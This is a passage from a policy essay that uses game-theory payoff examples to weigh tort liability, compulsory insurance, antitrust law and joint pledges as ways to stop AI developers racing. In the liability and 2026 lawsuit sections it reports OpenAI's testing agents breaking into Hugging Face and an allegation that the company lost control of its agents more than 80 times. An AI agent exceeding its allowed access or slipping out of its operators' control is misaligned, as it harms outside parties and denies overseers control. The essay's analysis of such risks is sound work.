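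That advantage depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes something other than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. A developer that would lose everything in a disaster ends up with nothing in that case, whether or not it spent money on safety beforehand. AI safety work takes both money and time, so neither result settles which rule suits AI developers better.

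Companies can also make themselves unable to pay. A developer with assets of 600 could move its riskiest training into a subsidiary with assets of 200, or borrow so much against its assets that lenders would take most of them in a bankruptcy. If the courts respect the arrangement, the expected cost of racing falls from 30 to 10. Paying victims before lenders would help, and would give lenders a reason to ask what the developer is doing.

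### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) when a smaller incident brings them to court.

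For the developer that can pay only 200, the risk of the large harm makes racing cost 10. Suppose racing also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a separate, smaller incident that does 20 of damage. Ordinary compensation for that incident raises the cost of racing by 4, to 14, and the developers still race. If the developer has to pay more than 25 for the small incident, which it can afford, the game becomes a stag hunt. If it has to pay more than 75, which it can also afford, restraint is dominant.

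The scheme depends on small incidents being common enough. If racing raises the chance of one by only 1 percentage point, taking everything the developer has each time adds just 2 to the cost of racing, and the prisoner's dilemma remains. Weil acknowledges that his scheme can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a developer that did this would cut its expected liability from racing back to 10 and keep racing. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes basing punitive damages largely on how closely the harm in court is tied to the catastrophic risk, so that a developer pays most when preventing that harm would also have reduced the risk. But a court would need to estimate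 that connection for a disaster that has never happened.

American law would also have to change, since it strictly limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss does only 2 of damage, a court that adds punitive damages of nine times that amount awards 20 in all. This brings the expected cost of racing to 14, which is too low. The limit therefore matters most for the incidents on which Weil's scheme most depends, those that were alarming but did little damage.

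### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can supply money that the developer lacks, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's $30,000 company bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise have to bear. The law would therefore have to require the insurance. Weil favours a requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the notice of a talk he gave at Harvard (2026).

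If developers must insure against the full harm of 1,000, an insurer that can tell whether a developer is racing will charge it 50 more for doing so. Restraint is then dominant, even for a developer that could never have paid 1,000 itself. An insurer that cannot tell charges the same premium either way, so racing costs the developer nothing extra. Without insurance, racing would have cost a developer with 200 to lose 10. Compulsory insurance can therefore make racing more attractive when insurers cannot detect it.

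Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, draws the same distinction, finding that insurance requirements tend to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care a company takes and weaken them when they cannot. The extra premium for racing works like an expected penalty, so the same limits of 15 and 25 apply. Insurers would need regular reports from someone inside the company, much as rivals do when they check an agreement. Shavell also warns that such requirements may keep out companies with few assets, even when their work would be worthwhile.

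Insurers have been moving away from AI risk in 2026. In August, they appeared to be preparing to exclude it from coverage (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Most other policies do not mention AI. This omission could leave claims in dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

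Those reports are mainly about businesses that use AI, but the companies that build it have a similar problem. Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was 1,500 times the largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53, so liability can already cost developers far more than state fines. But victims of an AI accident may find it much harder to prove their case than copyright holders, who know what they own and can often show that someone copied it.

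If the law required developers to carry insurance that nobody sells, it would amount to a ban on development. A smaller requirement could still help. If insurers that can observe racing sell 150 of cover to a developer with 200 in assets, racing costs the developer 17.5 instead of 10, which is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 75 per cent.

Some proposals to revive the insurance market aim to speed up the adoption of AI rather than discourage racing. Allen (2026), for example, suggests four policies for this purpose in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cheaper cover for AI users might be good for the economy, but it would not slow developers unless their own premiums depended on how they behaved.

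### Government backstops and shared liability

A government backstop pays for harm above a set amount. Victims get their money, and insurers may return to the market because they know the most they can lose. The danger is that the backstop also limits what the developer owes. A developer that can pay 600 expects to lose 30 by racing, so restraint is its dominant strategy. If the government covers everything above 200 for free, that expected loss falls to 10 and the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The government could charge developers for the backstop according to their conduct, but then it would need to know who was racing, just as an insurer would.

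The US nuclear industry shares part of the cost of an accident among companies. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator of a large reactor buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator pays a share of the rest, up to a limit. The law also caps the industry's total liability, and Congress decides what happens beyond the cap.

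Suppose five AI developers agree to pay up to 200 each for an accident caused by any of them, so that together they can cover a harm of 1,000. The developer that caused the accident still pays only 200, so racing still costs it 10. But if it races, the other four also lose another 10 each on average. This gives every developer a financial reason to care how carefully the others work, even one that is also racing or no longer hopes to win.

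This gives rivals a reason to watch one another and to require an inspection before anyone joins. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although they were also motivated by fear of stricter regulation and of losing public support. For AI developers, inspections would change the game only if the pool acted on the findings, for example by charging a member that races an extra contribution. An expected extra cost above 5, added to the 10 that racing already costs, would produce a stag hunt, and an extra cost above 15 would make restraint the dominant strategy.

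Members of a small pool have more reason to watch each other. If 100 companies paid up to 10 each, a member would expect to lose only 0.5 from another member's racing, and might leave the inspections to others. But in a pool of five AI companies that use similar methods, the members could have accidents at about the same time, leaving too little money for all the victims. Members would also share an interest in denying that any of them had caused harm, since all would have to pay.

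### Proving who caused the harm

Victims can collect only if they can show who hurt them. If they succeed in two cases out of five, expected liability falls from 50 to 20, and restraint is no longer the dominant strategy. The developer often holds the evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing, according to KQED. A less capable victim might never have learned whose agents they were. Developers would be easier to hold liable if the law made them keep records of what their agents do and give those records to victims.

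Even when it is clear whose system caused the harm, a victim suing for negligence usually has to show that the developer's carelessness probably caused it. Suppose the chance of harm is 6 per cent if the developer shows restraint and 11 per cent if it races. If it races and harm occurs, and there is no other evidence, the probability that racing caused the harm is 5 in 11, or about 45 per cent. A court that requires more than 50 per cent would award nothing, although racing nearly doubled the danger. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim has to show only that the system caused the harm.

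Some disasters might leave no working courts, or no victims able to sue. If these account for 3 of the 5 percentage points of risk that racing adds, even a developer that could pay for all other harm expects to pay only 20. Its leaders may still fear such a disaster for their own sake, but liability gives them no further reason to prevent it. Weil's punitive damages could make up some of the difference if smaller incidents come first. Otherwise somebody has to stop the dangerous work before the harm occurs.

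### Liability alongside regulation

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should have the main role because it directly addresses the core problem of advanced AI. He is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate properly. Askell and colleagues note that economists have long debated whether using liability and safety regulation together is efficient.

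Because companies can pay only so much, there is good reason to use both liability and fines. In the example, liability that costs a racing developer 10 changes nothing on its own. An expected fine of 16 alone produces only a stag hunt, in which each developer must be more than 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Together they cost a racing developer 26, which makes restraint the better choice whatever the other does. Regulators can also act before a disaster, while courts can deal with harms that no regulator foresaw. If a developer breaks a safety rule, its victims may also find it easier to prove negligence.

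These advantages disappear if following the rules protects a company from being sued. A developer that met weak standards would then have no financial reason to deal with a danger it knew about but the regulator did not. Amodei holds that compliance should not bring immunity, and such a rule would avoid this problem.

### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the most direct test so far. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It describes the attack on Hugging Face as entirely foreseeable and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied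 that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and, as Boone reports, to give up any profits from the risky practices. One advantage of taking away profits over awarding ordinary damages is that nobody has to put a value on the harm. But, as with fines, a developer that expects to escape liability some of the time will still race unless courts take more than it gained.

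Other states have sued over ordinary use of ChatGPT. Florida sued on 1 June, naming Altman personally and claiming both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state is seeking damages, the company's gains and up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children or dangerous advice to adults. These cases could show how courts apply old liability rules to AI, but they deal with released products, so a developer could respond by making its chatbot safer without slowing its research.

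Some evidence suggests that an incident can slow a developer before any court rules. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. A coalition of states had written to the company earlier that month, but OpenAI also had customers to reassure and was preparing to sell shares, so nobody outside the company can say how much the fear of lawsuits contributed.

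In 2025, legislators proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The federal AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under product liability law, while the federal RISE Act would protect developers from some suits if they published information about their models. A Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable for some harms to people who were not using their systems. US legislation on AI has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Federal bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

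## Making agreements between rivals lawful under antitrust law

Developers that do not want to wait for new rules, or for lawsuits after an accident, could agree among themselves to slow down. But antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, limits what rivals may agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, outlaws every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". An agreement to develop AI more slowly could violate this rule even if everyone who signs it fears a disaster.

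### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, whatever their purpose or effect. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause has the form of an output restriction, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

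*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) shows how hard it would be to defend an agreement among AI developers to slow down. A college sports association had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Supreme Court explained that judges ordinarily condemn output limits per se, without examining their actual effects, because they are so likely to harm competition. It made an exception for the association because teams must agree on some rules before they have any games to sell. The association still lost under the rule of reason, which does examine a restraint's effects on competition. AI developers would struggle to use the same exception, because each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help. They would have to argue that nobody can offer a safe model unless everyone slows down.

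In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price for engineering work. It argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the association could not defend its ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in one industry.

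Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But the engineers had also appealed to public safety, and a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired an engineer. The two cases differ mostly in scale, and a developer's lawyers can't be sure a judge would think the difference large enough.

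### Which designs carry the most risk

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead considers the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe. The antitrust risk of each version depends mainly on how firmly the developers commit to each other.

| Design | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary pauses | Nothing; each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
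| Common auditor | Each signs its own contract with one auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a dangerous model | Substantial, but easier to defend than a pact |
| Formal pact | Developers promise each other to test, notify and pause | High; a court may condemn it per se |
| Legal requirement | Nothing to each other; the law orders the pause | None for obeying the law |

A common auditor lowers the antitrust risk because developers do not contract with each other and have no say in the test results. But when one developer's model fails, the others have to stop work too, which works like an output restriction. Felstead thinks that independent, objective tests would at least give developers a reasonable argument for applying the rule of reason.

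He also points out that the features that make a pact effective increase its legal risk. Developers are more likely to keep to a pact if it commits them in writing, makes them notify each other of dangerous results, lets outsiders verify compliance and punishes breaches. In court, these features would prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Price-fixing cartels also monitor their members and punish cheats to keep them to the agreement. The design with the least legal risk, in which each developer decides for itself when to pause, gives developers no assurance that their rivals will pause too.

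Because the race is repeated, developers could partly avoid this problem by coordinating without an agreement. Felstead notes that courts do not treat tacit coordination, in which rivals adjust to each other without agreeing to anything, as a breach of Section 1. A developer could therefore set its own limit, let evaluators confirm its compliance, and resume racing if its rivals raced. As the first section showed, the threat to resume can sustain restraint in a repeated race without any promise. But developers would have to be careful about what they told each other, because a court can infer an agreement from words and conduct.

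OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival shows how small the difference can be between a company's own decision and an agreement with a rival. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that a promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI also promised to start assisting the rival. The rival would presumably have to accept that help, and the two companies would then have an agreement that reduces competition.

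Inspections can also create legal risk if they reveal information, such as planned prices or release dates, that rivals can use to compete less. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting only whether a developer has stayed within the limit.

### What legal risk does to the payoffs

Suppose each developer expects joint restraint to cost it 10 in lawyers' fees and possible damages. Its payoff from joint restraint, *a*, falls from 60 to 50, and its gain from defecting rises from 15 to 25, which equals its loss from restraining alone. Without the legal cost, a penalty between 15 and 25 produced a stag hunt. With the legal cost, no penalty does, because racing is dominant if the penalty is below 25 and restraint is dominant if it is above 25. A moderate penalty combined with trust therefore no longer works.

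| Expected legal cost | *a* | Gain from defecting | Penalties that produce a stag hunt | Penalties that make restraint dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 15 | 15–25 | Above 25 |
| 5 | 55 | 20 | 20–25 | Above 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | None | Above 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 35 | None; 25–35 produces chicken | Above 35 |

The penalties in this table must come from the pact itself or from liability for harm. If a law required the restraint, developers would not need a pact and the legal cost would disappear.

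Even a small legal cost means a developer must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. With a penalty of 22 and no legal cost, a developer holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 30 per cent likely to do the same. A legal cost of 5 raises that threshold to 60 per cent. In a repeated race, a legal cost of 10 in every round of joint restraint raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain restraint from 0.375 to 0.625.

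The cost can be high because private plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can collect three times what they lost. Suppose a pact costs a developer's customers 20, and they have a one in six chance of winning in court. They would receive 60 if they won, so the developer expects to pay 10. If the court applies the per se rule, customers do not have to show that the pact did more harm than good, and their chance of winning might rise to one in two. The developer then expects to pay 30, which reduces the value of joint restraint to 30. Neither developer would sign, because racing together is worth 35.

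Developers would owe less in damages for a pact that fails than for one that holds. If they sign it and then race anyway, their customers lose little, so damages of three times that loss are still small. The example therefore subtracts the legal cost only from *a*, although in practice developers would bear some of it, such as lawyers' fees, whatever they did after signing.

Developers who make an agreement also risk criminal prosecution under the Sherman Act, which allows fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison sentences of up to ten years for individuals. Prosecutors mostly use these powers against secret cartels, so they are unlikely to use them against a public safety pact. Still, the maximum corporate fine is a hundred times the largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The Justice Department also offers not to prosecute the first cartel member that reports the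 others. This helps make price-fixers distrust each other, and it could do the same to developers if prosecutors treated their pact as a cartel.

### The 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial, and that they hope to represent a class of consumers.

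The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay on pacing as an offer to rivals. In it, he wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

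In the complaint, the plaintiffs also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept this argument, a developer will take a legal risk just by asking in public whether a safety agreement is lawful.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Several companies can want a slower pace, and even work together on safety, without such an agreement. To win damages, customers would also have to show that they lost something, for example by estimating how much better their subscriptions would have been without the alleged agreement. No court has yet ruled on whether there was an illegal agreement.

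The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency to regulate AI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Developers therefore take much less risk by campaigning together for a law that would slow them all down than by slowing down together while they wait for it.

### Does antitrust law really prevent safety work?

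Much cooperation between rivals on safety is probably lawful already. Felstead thinks testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Six large companies also share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

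The argument that antitrust uncertainty still does harm is strongest where companies need to act quickly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's more capable one. US companies suspect Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, but each company sees only some of the evidence. The Forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

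Release delays raise a similar problem. Suppose several companies want to give the government more than 30 days to test a model before release, but none wants to lose customers by doing so alone. They could solve this by agreeing to wait longer, but the agreement could resemble an output restriction. The companies might also want to give only trusted partners access to powerful new models at first, but this would do little to prevent distillation if one company released a comparable model to everyone.

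This evidence comes mostly from companies and lawyers who want the law to change. Just Security's contributors helped develop the bill they recommend, and they acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also stop companies from cooperating. A developer that prefers to race has a reason to blame antitrust law for its failure to cooperate. If Lehane's account is right, three leading companies worked together for weeks without an exemption, so legal uncertainty does not prevent all cooperation. It could still keep companies from making the binding promises that would reassure their rivals.

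### What the agencies can do

| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Explains how federal agencies would judge cooperation | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| Business review letter | Tells companies whether the Justice Department plans to sue over a specific proposal | Often takes months, and the department can change its mind |
| Wider research law | Guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages | Now excludes output restrictions |
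| Statutory exemption | Makes specified cooperation lawful | Developers may have to prove that they qualify |
| Legal mandate | Makes an agreement between rivals unnecessary | Lawmakers must set the limit |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law. In December 2024 they withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 the Justice Department announced that the agencies were seeking public comments on new guidance. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in August Just Security reported that they had issued no guidance on cooperation over AI security.

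Bringing back the old guidelines would not help much. They offered "safety zones" to companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, and to joint research that faced at least three independent competitors. A pact that included all the leading developers would almost certainly fail both tests. New guidelines would have to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

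Guidance would not stop a case like *Buist*. If federal enforcement accounts for only 2 of the 10 units of legal cost, guidance that removed that cost would raise *a* from 50 to 52. The gain from defecting would then be 23, so only penalties between 23 and 25 would produce a stag hunt. Similarly, the agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

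Developers could also send the Justice Department a specific plan and ask for a business review letter. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. Felstead suggests that AI developers have apparently not asked for a letter because the department may decline, which would leave them with more uncertainty and the fear of an investigation. Just Security considers the procedure too slow for urgent security problems, but it might suit a standing agreement with a common auditor, which developers could plan months in advance. Developers that want such an agreement have good reason to ask for a letter, though any that prefer to race may be happy to leave the law unclear.

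### What Congress can do

Congress already protects some joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the agencies, the act can also limit damages to what plaintiffs actually lost. In the earlier example, that limit lowers the expected cost of a case under the rule of reason from 10 to about 3.3, so penalties above about 18.3 produce a stag hunt again.

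However, the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Joint safety tests may qualify, but a joint pause probably does not. Felstead proposes an amendment that would cover a pause if it is linked to a specific risk, agreed through a transparent process, limited in time, and open to review. The act's main protection also applies only to companies that make or perform a contract, so it would not help researchers who need to warn a rival informally the same day.

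A new exemption could go further. In July 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Just Security, it would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI, if they do so to address one of six security risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers.

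Under the bill, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Before coordinating a delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to stop cooperation that broke antitrust law. A court could also stop a well-meant agreement if it was likely to make those risks worse.

These conditions make the bill harder to misuse but also less reassuring to developers. A company that fears a disaster may also welcome a break from an expensive race, and a plaintiff could argue that safety was not its only purpose. If this risk leaves an expected legal cost of 4, *a* is 56 and a penalty must exceed 19 to produce a stag hunt. The bill would not protect an agreement to slow down for other reasons, such as giving workers time to adapt.

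Even a perfect exemption would only restore the original payoffs. The developers would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, so they would also need penalties or some other way to hold each other to the agreement. An exemption that protected conversations but not sanctions would do little to help them enforce it.

If Congress ordered developers to stop at certain capability levels, they could stop together without conspiring. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. A mandate would not require developers to agree to anything, but lawmakers would face the regulator's problem of setting the right limit. An intermediate option is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Using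 it would require a president who wanted AI companies to slow down, and Felstead leaves the details for future research.

### The dispute over an exemption

The current administration has shown little sympathy for the idea. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established ones cooperate. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

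The administration's reply in October was blunter, judging by the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Law360 describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is much more than the narrow waiver for certain safety conversations that Amodei's essay mentions. Part of the dispute may therefore be about how much the companies are asking for.

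Some critics outside the government agree with Ferguson. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The running example shows why their suspicion is reasonable. Suppose an exemption also let developers discuss prices, and higher prices raised the value of joint restraint from 60 to 80. Joint restraint would then be worth more than the 75 a developer gets by racing alone, so the game would become a stag hunt even without a penalty. The pact would be easier to keep, but customers would pay more. An exemption therefore needs to forbid agreements on prices and customers, even though they would make the pact easiest to keep.

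Others think existing law already leaves enough room. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, but many want guidance or a prompt review letter. One says industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another recommends a standard-setting organisation, and a third prefers direct regulation to cooperation between companies.

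One of the Chamber's experts sees a problem with relying on existing law. If a pause reduces competition, a court can approve it only by weighing that harm against public safety, a different kind of benefit. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such weighing, and allowing it would encourage other industries with popular causes to ask for the same treatment. The expert therefore wants agencies to issue guidance, which they can withdraw more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But guidance cannot overrule the Supreme Court, so it would be a weak defence if private plaintiffs challenged the pact.

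Felstead wants more legal protection than most of these experts, but he also rejects a general exemption. The two sides differ least over sharing information about dangers, which reduces competition very little, and most over binding agreements to slow down, which developers need most if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Congress came closer to acting than the public argument suggests. Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

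### Europe and the UK

An American exemption would not protect companies from competition law elsewhere. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". The UK's Competition Act 1998 has almost the same wording. A joint pause on AI development fits this wording even more plainly than it fits the Sherman Act's.

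An agreement between rivals about technical development can be illegal even if it does not fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers were holding back a technology that would have protected the public, which is the opposite of what a safety pact is for.

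Both European systems allow an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Developers that agreed on common tests or a short delay but still competed on price and quality would be more likely to meet these conditions than developers that agreed to stop training altogether. But companies usually have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and a mistake can bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover in either system. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is normally 3 per cent, so a company could be fined more for agreeing to slow down than for breaking the safety rules.

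The UK has a possible model for solving this problem. In 2023 its Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on environmental agreements between competitors. The authority invited companies to discuss their plans in advance, and said it would not fine them for an agreement if they had discussed it openly and the authority had raised no concerns. For agreements on climate change, it also counts benefits to all UK consumers, including those who don't buy the products affected. Similar guidance for AI safety would let developers count the benefit to everyone of preventing disasters, which is the benefit US courts seem least willing to consider.

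## Making joint commitments that rivals can rely on

Where antitrust law lets developers promise each other restraint, each still has to decide whether to believe the others. In the running example, a developer that trusts a false promise gets 10, while one that ignores it and races gets 35. Whether a promise deserves trust depends mainly on what the developer making it would lose by breaking it.

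### Four kinds of promise

Cheap talk is a promise that a developer can make or break without directly changing its payoffs. It cannot end a prisoner's dilemma, but it can help in a stag hunt, where a developer does best by keeping its promise if its rival believes it. In 1990, the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player who plans to break such a promise may still make it, because that player also benefits if the other believes it. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer that plans to race gets 50 if its rival restrains and 35 if its rival races too, so it will make the same promise as an honest developer.

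People often believe promises that nothing enforces. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested a stag hunt, a game in which the best joint outcome is also the riskier one to aim for. Pairs who could not communicate almost never reached that outcome. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could. If AI developers are in a stag hunt, statements from all of them may help much more than a statement from one.

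Breaking some promises damages a developer's reputation. This loss, *R*, works like a penalty that applies only to developers that have made a promise. Suppose A promises to restrain and B promises nothing, so B races. If *R* is 30, A keeps its word and gets 10. If *R* is 20, A breaks its word and gets 15, which is the 35 from racing minus the lost reputation. In both cases, A would have done better by promising nothing. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has good reason to avoid unconditional promises, to word them vaguely, or to withdraw them if its rivals don't follow.

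A developer can avoid this loss by promising to restrain only as long as its rival does. It then loses *R* only if it races while the rival restrains, and it still gets 35 if both race. If both developers make this promise and *R* is above 15, the game becomes a stag hunt. The trust threshold falls from 83 per cent when *R* is 20 to 50 per cent when *R* is 40. Even a very large *R* cannot make restraint dominant, because the promise does not apply when the rival races.

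Conditional promises work much better if developers can see what their rivals do. Suppose B has made such a promise with an *R* of 20, and A visibly restrains first. B gets 60 by restraining too and 55 by racing, so it restrains. But A gets only 10 until B responds, and if each waits for the other to go first, both keep racing. A pledge that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed it would avoid this problem.

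If one party breaks a contract, the other can sue for damages or a court order to stop the breach. The contract needs exact terms, and between rivals it carries the antitrust risks already described.

| Promise | Cost of breaking it | In a prisoner's dilemma | In a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | None | Changes nothing | Can help both choose restraint |
| Unconditional promise by one developer | Reputation | Leaves its maker worse off | Can persuade the rival to restrain |
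| Conditional promises by both | Reputation, if the rival kept its word | Produce a stag hunt if the cost exceeds 15 | Lower the trust threshold |
| Contract | Damages or a court order | Can enforce restraint | Reduces the need for trust |

Some public promises also have legal force. The FTC can treat a company's false statements to consumers as a deceptive practice, and it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. California's SB 53 gives legal force to published safety frameworks. Such rules make promises more believable, but they give developers a reason to promise less.

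### What common knowledge adds

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge can decide the outcome of a stag hunt.

Suppose A and B are both worried about AI, and each would hold back if it were at least 71 per cent sure that the other would too. Each has learned privately that the other is worried, but A thinks there is only an even chance that B knows about A's worries. If B doesn't know, it will expect A to race and will race too. A therefore sees at most a 50 per cent chance that B will hold back, so A races. If B reasons the same way, both race even though each knows that the other is worried.

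If both rivals sign a public statement, each sees the other sign and knows that the other has seen it too. Private messages are a poor substitute. *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, describes two players who confirm each other's messages over a connection that sometimes loses one. If they reason perfectly, they never risk acting together, however many confirmations get through. Real people don't reason this strictly, but they may also hesitate when they can't tell what the other side has heard.

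Common knowledge does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone knows that racing is every developer's best choice, everyone also knows that all will race. In a stag hunt, developers need to know that each would hold back if the others did. Knowing that everyone is worried isn't enough, because a worried developer may still prefer to race.

### Pledges from 2023 to 2025

The first joint pledges by AI companies were mostly about safety work rather than the speed of development. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

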